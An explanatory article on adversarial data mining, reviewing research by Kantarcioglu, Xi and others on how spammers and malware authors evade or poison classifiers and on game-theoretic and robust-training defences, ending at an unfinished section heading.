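# Murat Kantarcioglu on adversarial data mining for cybersecurity

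## Why attackers who adapt defeat ordinary classifiers

Adversarial data mining is the study of how to learn from data that someone deliberately changes to defeat the learner. It developed around computer security, where programs classify email, software and network traffic as legitimate or malicious, and where spammers and malware writers have good reason to find out what those programs let through. The computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu and the statistician Bowei Xi of Purdue University have long worked in the field. Kantarcioglu received his doctorate from Purdue in 2005 and was a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas before he moved to Virginia Tech, according to *Murat Kantarcioglu*, a profile from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

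### How a filter learns, and what its mistakes cost

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes by rules learned from examples. To build one, the data miner (the defender) collects items that people have already labelled, measures properties of each item (attributes), and runs an algorithm that calculates how strongly each attribute indicates one class or the other. In a spam filter, the attributes are mostly words. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek used almost 290,000 attributes to train their filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had marked as spam or legitimate.

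The most popular method at the time was naive Bayes, which treats every word as a separate piece of evidence and adds the pieces up:

$$\text{score}(x) = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{legit})}$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th attribute of message $x$. A word that appears more often in spam than in legitimate mail raises the score, and a word with the opposite pattern lowers it. The filter blocks the message if the score passes a threshold. Because the score is a sum, enough words that lower it can cancel out the words that raise it.

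A false negative is a malicious item that the classifier passes, and a false positive is a legitimate item that it blocks. Moving the classifier's threshold reduces one error and increases the other. The two are rarely equally harmful. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) penalized their filter 1 point for letting a spam message in and 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate one. This imbalance helps the spammer because the data miner cannot block everything that looks doubtful.

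Ordinary classifiers rely on the i.i.d. assumption that training data and future data are independent draws from the same distribution. In *Adversarial Learning* (2017), Kantarcioglu, Xi and Zhou trace the weakness of every standard learning algorithm under attack to that assumption. A spam filter's weights, for example, reflect how often each word appeared in past spam. Once an attacker changes the wording to get past the filter, future spam comes from a different distribution, and the old weights no longer fit it.

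### Evasion and poisoning

An adversary can attack a classifier in two ways. In evasion, it alters its malicious items until the trained classifier accepts them as legitimate. In poisoning, it corrupts the training data so that the classifier learns the wrong rule.

Kantarcioglu, Xi and Zhou think evasion is a more common threat than poisoning, because poisoning works only if the adversary can access the training set and control the label on the poisoned item, and the data miner doesn't notice the damage when testing the classifier on clean data. Evasion, such as disguising a spam message, requires none of this. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reaches the same conclusion. It calls poisoning unrealistic, whereas evasion requires only the ability to submit an item and observe the result.

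For spam, the argument is weaker than it looks, because a spam filter learns from the mail that arrives and anyone can send mail. In 2008 the computer scientist Blaine Nelson reported that an adversary who controls 1% of the training messages can make a spam filter unusable. The adversary sends messages full of ordinary words and doesn't need to change any labels, because recipients correctly mark the messages as spam. After retraining, the filter treats those words as evidence of spam and starts to remove legitimate mail. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a survey of 271 AI practitioners, concluded that the basic assumptions behind all six kinds of attack it covered, including poisoning, are relevant in practice, but the number of organisations vulnerable to poisoning is unknown. Evasion is probably the more common attack, but the difficulty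 of poisoning depends heavily on where the training data come from.

### Is this just concept drift?

Data also change when nobody is attacking. Researchers call a change in the data's statistical properties over time concept drift, and they usually handle it by retraining the classifier. Kantarcioglu and Xi's slides for a 2016 tutorial, *Adversarial Data Mining for Cyber Security*, state that adversarial learning "is not concept drift" and "is not online learning".

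The argument that adversarial change differs from concept drift goes back to Dalvi and colleagues. Methods for concept drift allow the source of the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier. Shoppers' tastes, for example, change regardless of which model a shop uses to predict them. Spammers, however, change their messages to get past the current filter, and each update gives them a new filter to evade.

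Online learning means updating a model as items arrive one at a time. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, set it aside because, to their knowledge, such work did not deal with an adversary who changes the underlying distribution. That seems a little hasty, because much online-learning theory makes no assumption about where the data come from, so its guarantees hold even against a hostile source. But it generally leaves out the adversary's own interest, such as what a spammer earns from a message that gets through and what the disguise costs.

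Researchers also use the word "drift" for deliberate change. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) treats attackers' changes as a special category, "adversarial drift", which does damage and is designed to evade ordinary drift detectors. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) counts the constant evolution of malware simply as drift.

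Kantarcioglu and Xi look right that a defence against drift does not necessarily stop deliberate evasion. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) attacked AdvDA, a malware detector designed to keep up with drift. An attacker who had full access to the model and could directly alter its numerical inputs evaded it every time. An attacker who could only query the detector, and who had to keep the malware working, succeeded 13% of the time. The second figure is still far from zero, and it is the better guide to practice because directly altered inputs need not correspond to any program that runs.

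### One move each, with everything known

Dalvi and colleagues at the University of Washington knew of no earlier systematic treatment of the problem. They modeled classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary, in which each side has its own costs and gains and makes one move.

The data miner first trains a naive Bayes filter on untampered mail, as if no adversary existed. The adversary, who knows the filter's weights exactly, then looks for the changes that would bring each blocked message under the threshold while losing the fewest points. In the simplest version, a spam message that gets through earns 20 points and each added word loses one, so the spammer can add up to 20 words without a net loss. If getting a message through would lose more points than it earns, the message goes out unchanged. Finding the best changes is related to the knapsack problem (choosing items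 of different weight and value to meet a target), which is hard in general, but Dalvi and colleagues gave an algorithm that solves it quickly to any precision the spammer wants.

Then the data miner replies. Knowing the adversary's costs, it can work out which original spam messages the adversary would have turned into the message now in front of the filter, and it adds up their probabilities:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x\,:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

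where $A(x)$ is what the adversary makes of message $x$. A message that only just looks innocent now becomes suspect, because that is where disguised spam ends up.

They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the penalty for blocking a legitimate message set at 10, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. Once the adversary added words, it missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the adversary-aware filter missed 164 and the ordinary filter missed 408. Oddly, the added-words attack also removed the filter's two false positives, because a spammer who can disguise a message seldom sends it undisguised, so mail that openly resembles spam is more likely to be legitimate.

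The recovery from 481 to 93 is impressive, but it depends on the data miner predicting the disguise exactly. The adversary in this experiment chooses its best attack against the old filter, without suspecting that it will face a new one. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that the two sides are unlikely to know everything about each other in practice, but hoped that each could at least make a rough guess.

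### A spammer who has to ask

Daniel Lowd, also at Washington, and Christopher Meek of Microsoft Research objected to the assumption of full knowledge. A real spammer does not know the filter's weights but can open an account behind the filter, send test messages and see which ones arrive. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), they examined how many test messages a spammer needs to find one that passes and is still close to the intended spam.

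A linear classifier, such as naive Bayes, adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold. When each attribute is the presence or absence of a word and every change counts equally, an adversary can provably always find a disguise that needs at most twice as many changes as the smallest one that works. The number of queries required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A spammer can do this without reconstructing the filter, which matters because even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict may be computationally intractable. In tests on the Hotmail filters, over half of the successful runs found a disguise that needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum.

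Their paper on good word attacks turned this into a method a spammer could use. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, then changes the second into the first, word by word, until the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds a dictionary word to this message, which is barely on the spam side. If the message now passes, the word is a "good" one, typical of legitimate mail. A longer version of the search ranks the good words by strength. A spammer with no access to the filter can guess good words by picking ones that are common in news reports or online discussion but rare in spam.

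Lowd and Meek tested a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter. Both are linear classifiers, but maximum entropy tunes its weights directly to separate spam from legitimate mail. They set each filter to block 10% of legitimate mail and estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

| How the spammer finds words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public text | 112 words, no queries | 149 words, no queries |
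| First good words found by testing | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

A spammer needs to add roughly 150 words to get spam past a filter without any feedback, and 30 with it. Adding random dictionary words made matters worse for the spammer, probably because so much spam already contained them. A filter's accuracy before the attack was a poor guide to how well it would withstand one. The maximum entropy filter started with 31% fewer false negatives than the other filter, but it was much easier to fool when the spammer could test messages against it, because it placed very large weights on some words.

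Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. Filters retrained on mail that included the attacks blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks. But these filters were tested against the kind of word list used in their retraining, and a spammer can find new words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed, and hoped, that data miners could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

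### Does the game ever end?

Rock-paper-scissors can illustrate the game theory terms for contests of this kind. Suppose the loser of each round pays the winner a dollar. This is a zero-sum game because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Any fixed choice, such as always playing rock, can lose every round. A player who picks among the three at random with equal odds breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. This is the minimax strategy, the one whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching alone, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. In a Stackelberg game, one side moves first and the other sees the move before responding. If rock-paper-scissors is played this way, the second player always wins.

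Spam filtering resembles a game played in turns, since each side can observe what the other has done. But the game is not zero-sum, because a spammer who removes the sales pitch will get past the filter and sell nothing, while the recipient loses very little. Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *Adversarial Data Mining*, therefore consider minimax defences too pessimistic, as these are designed for the most damaging attack whether or not anyone would profit from it.

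Dalvi and colleagues proved that such a game has an equilibrium in a special case, where each possible alteration either costs one unit or cannot be made at all, and left the general case open. They also ran the game for repeated rounds, assuming for simplicity that the spammer always models the current filter as naive Bayes. In the version where the spammer adds words, the players never reached an equilibrium. The spammer added the words that the filter counted as most innocent, and the next filter, trained on that spam, stopped treating them as innocent. The spammer then switched to other words, the first ones disappeared from spam, and a later filter counted them as innocent again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

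Constant adjustment and faster retraining both require effort from the data miner at every turn, and neither ends that cycle. Kantarcioglu and his co-authors therefore asked whether the game ever ends if each side keeps responding to the other, and if so, how good the data miner's classifier is at that point.

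## 2008 to 2011: judging a classifier by how it performs after the attacker adapts

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues answered these questions in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, submitted in 2008 and published online in 2010 and in print in 2011. Their opening example is malware that takes over a computer and sends spam from it. A data miner can catch it by flagging any computer that sends more than a certain number of emails. The attacker responds by sending fewer. But a computer that sends almost no spam earns almost nothing, so the attacker settles on the most profitable number that stays under the threshold. The game reaches an equilibrium when lowering the threshold any further would flag too many ordinary computers.

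An equilibrium can still be bad for the data miner, because a lot of spam may be getting through when both sides stop adapting. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues therefore proposed judging a classifier by its performance at equilibrium, and calculating this before spending money on deployment.

### Retraining as a move in the game

The model is a Stackelberg game with two moves. The adversary picks a transformation $T$ and applies it to its malicious items. The data miner observes the result and retrains the classifier to $h_T$, the best rule against $T$. Unlike the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment, the adversary knows that this retraining is coming, and looks for the transformation that pays best after the data miner has responded:

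$$W(T)=\int_{\{x\,:\,h_T \text{ passes } x\}} g(T,x)\,f_b^T(x)\,dx, \qquad T^e=\arg\max_{T} W(T)$$

Here $f_b^T$ is the distribution of malicious items after the transformation, and $g(T,x)$ is the profit from item $x$ if it passes. The integral covers only items that the retrained classifier lets through, so $W(T)$ is the adversary's expected profit per malicious item. The equilibrium consists of the transformation $T^e$ with the highest $W$ and the data miner's best rule against it.

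This game assumes that the data miner always retrains in time, as Lowd and Meek had hoped, and without penalty. Even under these favorable assumptions, the data miner may still do badly. In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik called repeated retraining a weak solution in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, because evasion is quick and labelling new examples is expensive.

The data miner cannot switch to another type of classifier mid-game, because that takes far more resources than adjusting the existing one. If the equilibrium is unsatisfactory, the data miner has to change the rules before playing again. In their later survey, Kantarcioglu and Xi list three ways to do this: make some attributes harder to change, monitor different attributes, or use another algorithm.

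In a simulation with one attribute, legitimate items had an average value of 5 and malicious items an average of 1, so the classifier started with an error rate of 0.22%. The adversary could multiply the values of its items by any number in a set range, but lost profit in proportion to how much each value changed. When this penalty was light, the equilibrium error rate was around 20%. Raising the penalty made little difference until it passed a threshold. Above that threshold, the adversary changed its items much less, and the error rate fell almost to its starting level.

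Penalties deterred the adversary much less when the attribute was either present or absent, as in many spam filters. Suppose a suspicious word appears in 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, and 80% of all mail is spam. If blocking a legitimate message is three times as bad as passing a spam message, the spammer does best to remove the word from 59% of the spam that contains it. About two-thirds of all spam then gets through. If the spammer removed the word more often, messages without it would be so likely to be spam that the best filter would block all mail. If blocking a legitimate message is six times as bad, the spammer removes the word from 81% of the spam that contains it, and the best filter passes all mail.

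Kantarcioglu and colleagues measure long-term success by the data miner's errors and the penalties for them. They also considered how little the adversary changes its items, but that measure can mislead because, when the penalty for blocking legitimate items is very high, the classifier passes more of everything and the adversary profits without much disguise. Kantarcioglu and Xi add that heavily disguised items may be harmless, so a data miner might tolerate a few of them. That is a fair point, but in the experiments a malicious item that passes carries the same penalty however much the adversary has disguised it.

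### Searching for the equilibrium

There is usually no formula for $T^e$, because every transformation leads to a different retrained classifier. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues estimate $W(T)$ by Monte Carlo sampling. They generate many malicious items, transform them, retrain the classifier, and average the profit over all items, counting zero for those the classifier blocks.

To find the best $T$, they propose simulated annealing, a search method modelled on the slow cooling of a physical system. The search starts from one transformation and repeatedly tries others close to it. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a worse transformation with probability

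$$\exp\left(\frac{W(T_{\text{new}})-W(T_{\text{current}})}{\text{temperature}}\right)$$

At a high temperature, simulated annealing accepts nearly any transformation, which stops it from getting stuck on one that is merely better than its neighbours. As the temperature falls, it accepts worse transformations less often.

This works with any type of classifier but is slow, because the search has to evaluate thousands of transformations. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues wrote that their tests of it went well but left out the details for lack of space. In experiments with one attribute, they searched a fine grid of values. With more attributes, they mostly used a shortcut that finds the adversary's best change to each attribute as if the classifier used only that attribute.

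They checked the shortcut against the exact answer in examples with two attributes. It gave an error rate of 12.3% in one example, where the true equilibrium error was 12.6%, and 3.4% in another, where the true figure was 5.6%. Underestimates are a concern because a search that misses the adversary's best attack tends to make the classifier look safer than it is.

### Choosing attributes

The model is mainly useful in practice for deciding which attributes to monitor. Attributes can be expensive to collect, and one that works well at first may lose its value once the adversary reacts. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues illustrate this with three attributes, of which the data miner can use only one. Legitimate items follow $N(1,1)$ on each, a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1. Half of all items are malicious, both kinds of error count equally, and an undisguised malicious item that gets past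 the classifier earns the adversary 1. The penalty is the profit the adversary loses for each unit of change to an item.

Before any attack, the best rule is a threshold halfway between the two averages. For $X_1$, the threshold is 2, which is one standard deviation from each average, so about 16% of each class falls on the wrong side. The threshold is 1.25 standard deviations from each average for $X_2$ and 1.5 for $X_3$.

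| Attribute | Malicious items | Penalty | Error before attack | Error at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $N(3,1)$ | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| $X_2$ | $N(3.5,1)$ | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| $X_3$ | $N(4,1)$ | 0 | 7% | 23% |

$X_3$ is the best attribute at first but becomes the worst after the adversary adapts, because the adversary can change it without penalty. The penalty for changing $X_1$ is so high that its error rate stays the same, but it never separated the classes very well. $X_2$ performs best after the adversary adapts, yet a data miner who ranked the attributes by initial accuracy alone or by penalty alone would not choose it.

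In a larger simulation, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues used the shortcut to test all 31 combinations of five attributes. Under attack, one pair's error rate rose from 2.3% to 29.7%, while another's rose only from 7.7% to 12.5%. Every successful combination included the attribute with the lowest penalty for changes, because its values varied so widely among malicious items that changing them gained the adversary little. The penalties alone therefore do not explain the difference. Using all five attributes gave the lowest error under attack, 6.1%, though the researchers considered a set of three, at 10.7%, effective and economical.

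### A test on loan applications

They also applied the method to 5,850 loans and loan applications from the website of Lending Club, an online lender. Each had 15 attributes, including income, credit score and home ownership. The lender reliably checked only the information from credit reports, so applicants could lie about the rest.

The "good" class consisted of loans that borrowers had repaid or were repaying on time. The "bad" class consisted of loans that the lender had written off or that were more than 30 days late. To enlarge the bad class, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues added applications that the site had removed for reasons such as missing forms. They made these applications look worse by lowering the credit score by three bands, cutting monthly income to a third, and tripling both the debt-to-income ratio and the share of available credit in use.

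A naive Bayes classifier classified 89.95% of applications correctly before any attack. The researchers then simulated an adversary who changed the bad applications, and retrained the classifier on the changed data. When all changes were free, accuracy fell to about 61% (61.52% in the paper's text and 61.25% in its table). Guessing would have achieved about 50%, because the two classes were roughly equal in size. When the adversary had to pay $500 for each one-step improvement in any of five credit attributes, accuracy was 72.28%. A classifier that used only half of the attributes, chosen by how well each worked after the attack, reached 70.92%.

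Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues concluded that the lender need not prepare for the worst case, and that doing so might force it to raise interest rates for everyone and lose good borrowers. The 11-point difference between free and costly changes supports the general idea that penalties matter, but it is weak evidence about real lending. The attacks were simulations, and the adversary chose them with the shortcut. Many people fall behind on loans without having lied. The researchers had also made part of the bad class look worse, so some of the initial accuracy, and perhaps some of the benefit of the penalties, came from differences they had introduced.

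### What each side knows

The game assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs. The adversary needs to know the data miner's costs to predict how the classifier will change. The data miner can retrain without knowing the adversary's payoffs, but needs them to calculate the equilibrium in advance, which is the purpose of the method.

Researchers commonly assumed that the data miner knew either the other side's payoffs or the probability of each possible set of payoffs. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) points out this assumption in earlier games, including one published by Wei Liu and Sanjay Chawla in 2009, and studies how to learn from people's observed choices instead.

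In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues name the 2011 game as an example of a model that assumes shared knowledge of payoffs. They consider this assumption unrealistic in security, where adversaries try to hide information. In their Bayesian alternative, the data miner describes its uncertainty about the adversary's aims and beliefs as a probability distribution. It draws many possible adversaries from that distribution, works out the best attack for each, and counts how often each attack occurs. It then chooses the defence with the best expected result against that mix of attacks.

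Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues partly answered this objection by arguing that a data miner can estimate payoffs in some applications, for example from what a borrower spends on improving a credit profile. When payoffs can't be estimated, the data miner can run the model with several penalties. A lender considering whether to verify home ownership could raise the penalty for lying about it and see how the equilibrium changes.

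Such what-if runs help compare options, but they don't show which penalty is realistic. In the loan study, accuracy stayed close to 72% for penalties of $300, $400, $500 and $600 and was 11 points lower when changes were free, so the forecast depends on whether lying really costs borrowers roughly that much. The Bayesian method at least assigns weights to the different possibilities, but the data miner still has to supply those weights.

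### Who moves first

In the 2011 game, the adversary moves first. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) reversed this order in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*. In their game, the data miner commits to a classifier, and the adversary, who can probe it, responds. They wrote that an adversary who leads "contradicts the intuition of an adversarial model-building problem", because the adversary would have to reveal how future data will differ before the data miner trains the classifier.

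A data miner who moves first has to find a classifier that will still work after the adversary's best response. This is a much harder calculation than fitting a classifier to the available data, which is all a miner who moves second has to do. Brückner and Scheffer found a manageable version of this problem. To test it on real email, they trained filters on samples of 400 old messages and ran them on later mail from four collections, three of which covered several years.

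Their most successful filter did significantly better in 69 comparisons and worse in 6 than an ordinary support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. Compared with a filter designed for a game in which both sides move at once, it did better in 16 and worse in 14. Allowing for an adversary clearly helped, but having the filter move first instead of simultaneously made little difference. They didn't test a version in which the adversary moves first.

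Kantarcioglu and Xi replied in their survey that their data miner has an advantage even though it moves second, because it chooses the attributes and the algorithm before the game starts. They added that the model could be extended to let the data miner accept a loss in order to punish the adversary.

Later work suggests that the right order depends on the system. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues argue that the side that adapts more slowly is the leader. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers adjust to it and the data miner leads. If the data miner retrains every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers have to plan for the filter's reaction, so they lead. Zrnic and colleagues proved that for logistic regression, a common type of classifier, neither side does worse when the adversary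 leads, and in some cases both do better.

The 2011 order of moves therefore suits a filter that its operator retrains constantly, while Brückner and Scheffer's is better for a classifier that adversaries can study for a long time. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) also makes the data miner the leader, because it models situations in which the classifier is likely to be public.

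### Can using fewer attributes help the adversary?

Li and Vorobeychik found that monitoring fewer attributes can make a classifier easier to evade. If a spam filter checks for "money" and "clearance", a spammer can write "cash" and "claerance" instead. The message still conveys the same meaning, but the filter misses any replacement that is not one of its attributes. A smaller set of attributes leaves the spammer more replacements to choose from.

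They trained four kinds of classifier on email from the Enron corpus, using between 5 and 1,000 attributes, and simulated spammers who looked for low-effort ways to evade each one. Without an attack, adding attributes usually stopped helping beyond a certain number, and that number was higher under attack. Attacks often did more damage when spammers could substitute similar words.

This criticism applies mainly to ordinary attribute selection. Li and Vorobeychik chose the attributes whose frequency differed most between spam and legitimate mail, and Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues had already warned against relying on initial accuracy. But the 2011 simulations have a related weakness, because they give each attribute a fixed penalty regardless of which other attributes the data miner monitors. In reality, replacing "money" with "cash" is an easy way to evade the filter only if the filter ignores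 "cash", so dropping one attribute can make another easier to evade.

Li and Vorobeychik proposed treating interchangeable words as a single attribute, which worked well on the Enron data but poorly on another set of emails. They also developed a game in which the data miner moves first and chooses attributes by taking the adversary's substitutions into account. This approach did better than all the alternatives they tested, including Brückner and Scheffer's filters, and it used more attributes as the simulated adversary became stronger.

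Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, kept the aim of using few attributes but changed how to pick them. Their method looks for the set $\theta$ of a given size that maximises

$$G(\theta)+\lambda S(\theta)$$

where $G$ is the classifier's accuracy without an attack and $S$ is the average number of changes that a malicious item needs to get through. The data miner sets $\lambda$ according to how much ordinary accuracy it will give up for security. The method adds or removes one attribute at a time, and for each candidate set it retrains the classifier and simulates attacks on it. Like the 2011 paper, it selects attributes by how they hold up under attack, but it needs no estimate of the adversary's profit.

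## 2012 to 2016: training classifiers for attacks that have not yet happened

The 2011 game requires an estimate of the adversary's profits, and the data miner retrains only after seeing the attack. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) avoided both in *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*. They assumed only that a malicious item loses its value if the adversary disguises it too heavily. A thief with a stolen credit card, for example, can keep purchases small enough to look ordinary, but small purchases bring in less. The data miner therefore assumes a limit on how much the adversary can change malicious items and trains an SVM in advance for the worst change within that limit.

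This is a minimax defence, a kind that Kantarcioglu and Xi consider too pessimistic, and the limit is meant to make it less so. Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis had taken a similar approach in 2006, training an SVM for an adversary who deletes up to a fixed number of attributes. Zhou and colleagues let the adversary increase or decrease any attribute.

### Two limits on the adversary

In a free-range attack, the adversary can move a malicious item anywhere within the valid range of each attribute. If $x_{ij}$ is the value of attribute $j$ in item $i$, the change $\delta_{ij}$ must satisfy

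$$C_f\,(x_j^{\min}-x_{ij})\;\le\;\delta_{ij}\;\le\;C_f\,(x_j^{\max}-x_{ij})$$

The data miner chooses $C_f$ between 0 (no attack) and 1 (the full range). The adversary needs to know only the smallest and largest plausible values.

In a restrained attack, the adversary moves each item towards a legitimate target $x^t$, such as the average legitimate email. The move must go in the direction of the target, and its size is limited to

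$$|\delta_{ij}|\;\le\;C_\xi\left(1-C_\delta\,\frac{|x^t_{ij}-x_{ij}|}{|x_{ij}|+|x^t_{ij}|}\right)|x^t_{ij}-x_{ij}|$$

Suppose an attribute has the value 10 and the target is 2, with $C_\delta=0.5$ and $C_\xi=1$. The distance between the two values is 8 and their sum is 12, so the bracketed term is $1-0.5\times 8/12$, or two-thirds. The adversary can therefore move the value by at most 5.33, to 4.67. If the value starts at 4, the adversary can move it five-sixths of the way to the same target. The farther an item is from looking legitimate, the smaller the share of the distance the adversary can move it. Raising $C_\delta$ weakens the attack and raising $C_\xi$ strengthens it. Zhou and colleagues advise adjusting one of them and leaving the other at 1.

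The formula's result depends on where zero lies on the scale. If 100 is added to both values in the example, the distance is still 8, but the adversary can now move 7.85. This is not a problem for word counts, which have a natural zero, but it matters more for attributes that the data miner has shifted or rescaled before training, as people often do with SVMs.

### Turning the worst case into a solvable problem

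An SVM gives each item a score $w\cdot x+b$, where $w$ holds the weights of the attributes, and here a positive score means malicious. Training penalises every item that is on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. To prepare for an attack, Zhou and colleagues add to each malicious item's penalty the largest drop in score that the adversary could cause:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\;1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)+t_i\bigr),\qquad t_i=\max_{\delta_i\text{ allowed}}\,(-w\cdot\delta_i)$$

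Here $y_i$ is 1 for malicious items and −1 for legitimate ones, and $C$ sets the weight given to avoiding errors relative to keeping a wide margin. The term $t_i$ is zero for legitimate items because the adversary can't alter them.

The difficulty is that the weights and the attack are both unknown and multiply each other. But for any given weights, the best free-range attack is easy to find. The adversary pushes every attribute with a positive weight as low as the limit allows, and every attribute with a negative weight as high as it allows. This gives

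$$t_i=C_f\sum_j\max\bigl(w_j(x_{ij}-x_j^{\min}),\;-w_j(x_j^{\max}-x_{ij})\bigr)$$

The formula no longer contains the attack and is now a sum of maxima of linear functions of $w$. The problem is therefore convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Zhou and colleagues reach an equivalent form through linear-programming duality and solve it with standard software. The restrained attack works the same way, except that the adversary moves an attribute only if moving it towards the target lowers the score.

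The data miner trains the classifier by solving one optimisation problem, without the long search that the 2011 method needed. The resulting boundary lies closer to the legitimate items than an ordinary SVM's, so an attacker must change a malicious item more to make it pass as legitimate.

### What caution gains and what it costs

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, of which 39.4% are spam. They trained on about 230 emails at a time and averaged the results over 10 runs. To simulate an attack, they moved each spam email in the test set part of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate one. An attack strength of 0.3 means the email moved 30% of the way. They deliberately made these attacks different from the ones the classifiers had been trained to expect. The table shows the share of emails classified correctly.

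| Attack strength | Ordinary SVM | Restrained, $C_\delta=0.5$ | Restrained, $C_\delta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.836 |
| 0.3 | 0.812 | 0.860 | 0.840 |
| 0.5 | 0.761 | 0.849 | 0.839 |
| 0.7 | 0.686 | 0.804 | 0.815 |
| 1.0 | 0.591 | 0.586 | 0.597 |

With $C_\delta=0.5$, the data miner loses one percentage point of accuracy when nobody attacks and gains almost 12 at attack strength 0.7. At full strength every classifier fails, because each spam email has become a copy of a legitimate one. A filter that let every email through would have an accuracy of 0.606.

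Free-range training did about as well on these emails. With $C_f=0.5$, its accuracy was 0.870 without an attack and 0.804 at strength 0.7. It did much worse on Webspam, a set of 350,000 web pages described by 254 attributes. With $C_f=0.9$, its accuracy was 0.606 at every attack strength, including zero, where an ordinary SVM scored 0.874. According to Xi's lecture slides, *A Game Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Machine Learning*, roughly 60% of the pages in this set are spam. A classifier that blocked every page would therefore have about this accuracy at every attack strength. Disguised spam could not get past it, but it would be useless because it would also block every legitimate page.

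The restrained model did better on Webspam, but the paper's claim that it loses no accuracy there without an attack holds only for low values of $C_\xi$. As $C_\xi$ rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's accuracy on unaltered pages fell from 0.873 to 0.822, compared with 0.871 for the ordinary SVM. Zhou and colleagues recommend values of at least 0.5, which made the model 1.6 to 4.9 percentage points less accurate than the SVM on these pages. At attack strength 0.5, setting $C_\xi$ to 0.5 raised accuracy from 0.659 to 0.772. The trade seems reasonable only if attacks are common.

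The restrained model isn't always better than the free-range one, either. On artificial data in which the two classes nearly overlapped, it scored at most 0.721 at strength 0.5, barely above the ordinary SVM's 0.714. Free-range training with $C_f=0.3$ reached 0.807 on the same kind of data, though it gave up about seven points when there was no attack.

A data miner still has to choose the limit. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with attacks that experts in the field consider plausible, then assuming progressively stronger ones until the classifier's performance starts to drop. Each attribute can have its own limit, so the data miner can mark some as impossible to change. Choosing limits this way is easier than estimating profits, but it still involves guessing about the adversary.

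The simulated attacks are also a weak test of equilibrium performance, because the adversary in them doesn't use any knowledge of the classifier. It picks a legitimate email at random and moves the spam towards it, whether or not the classifier uses the attributes that change. An adversary who knew the classifier's weights would concentrate on the attributes that matter most. The model is trained against such attacks and might hold up well, but the experiments don't test this. They also don't check whether a spam email could still sell anything after moving 70% of the way towards a legitimate work email.

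### Building the attack into training

Later in 2012, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Thuraisingham, in *Sparse Bayesian Adversarial Learning Using Relevance Vector Machine Ensembles*, tried the same idea with another type of classifier. A relevance vector machine scores a new item by its similarity to a small number of training items. They measured similarity as

$$K(x_i,x_j)=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k\eta_k\,(x_{ik}-x_{jk})^2\Bigr)$$

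where $\eta_k$ controls how much a difference in attribute $k$ counts. If $\eta_k$ is close to zero, two items look alike in that attribute however much they differ, just as if the adversary had copied the value from one to the other. The data miner can therefore simulate an attack without altering any data.

Training alternates between adjusting the $\eta$ values to make the malicious training items look less malicious to the current classifier and refitting the classifier. This shortcut is fast but can miss the worst attack, so the researchers trained many such classifiers, kept those that were more certain about malicious items than about legitimate ones, and combined their outputs by majority vote. If this selection is too strict, the combined classifier starts to block legitimate items.

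The results were mixed. On Spambase, with only about 115 training emails, the ensemble had an error rate of 32% to 34% for attack strengths up to 0.5. A one-class SVM, which learns the boundary of a single class and is not designed to handle an adversary, did slightly better at 31% to 32%. The ensemble did better only under stronger attacks. All these error rates are poor, since letting every email through would give an error rate of 39.4%. The benefit was clearer on Webspam, where the ensemble's error rate at strength 0.5 was 34%, compared with 45% for an ordinary relevance vector machine and 56% for an SVM.

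### Several kinds of attacker at once

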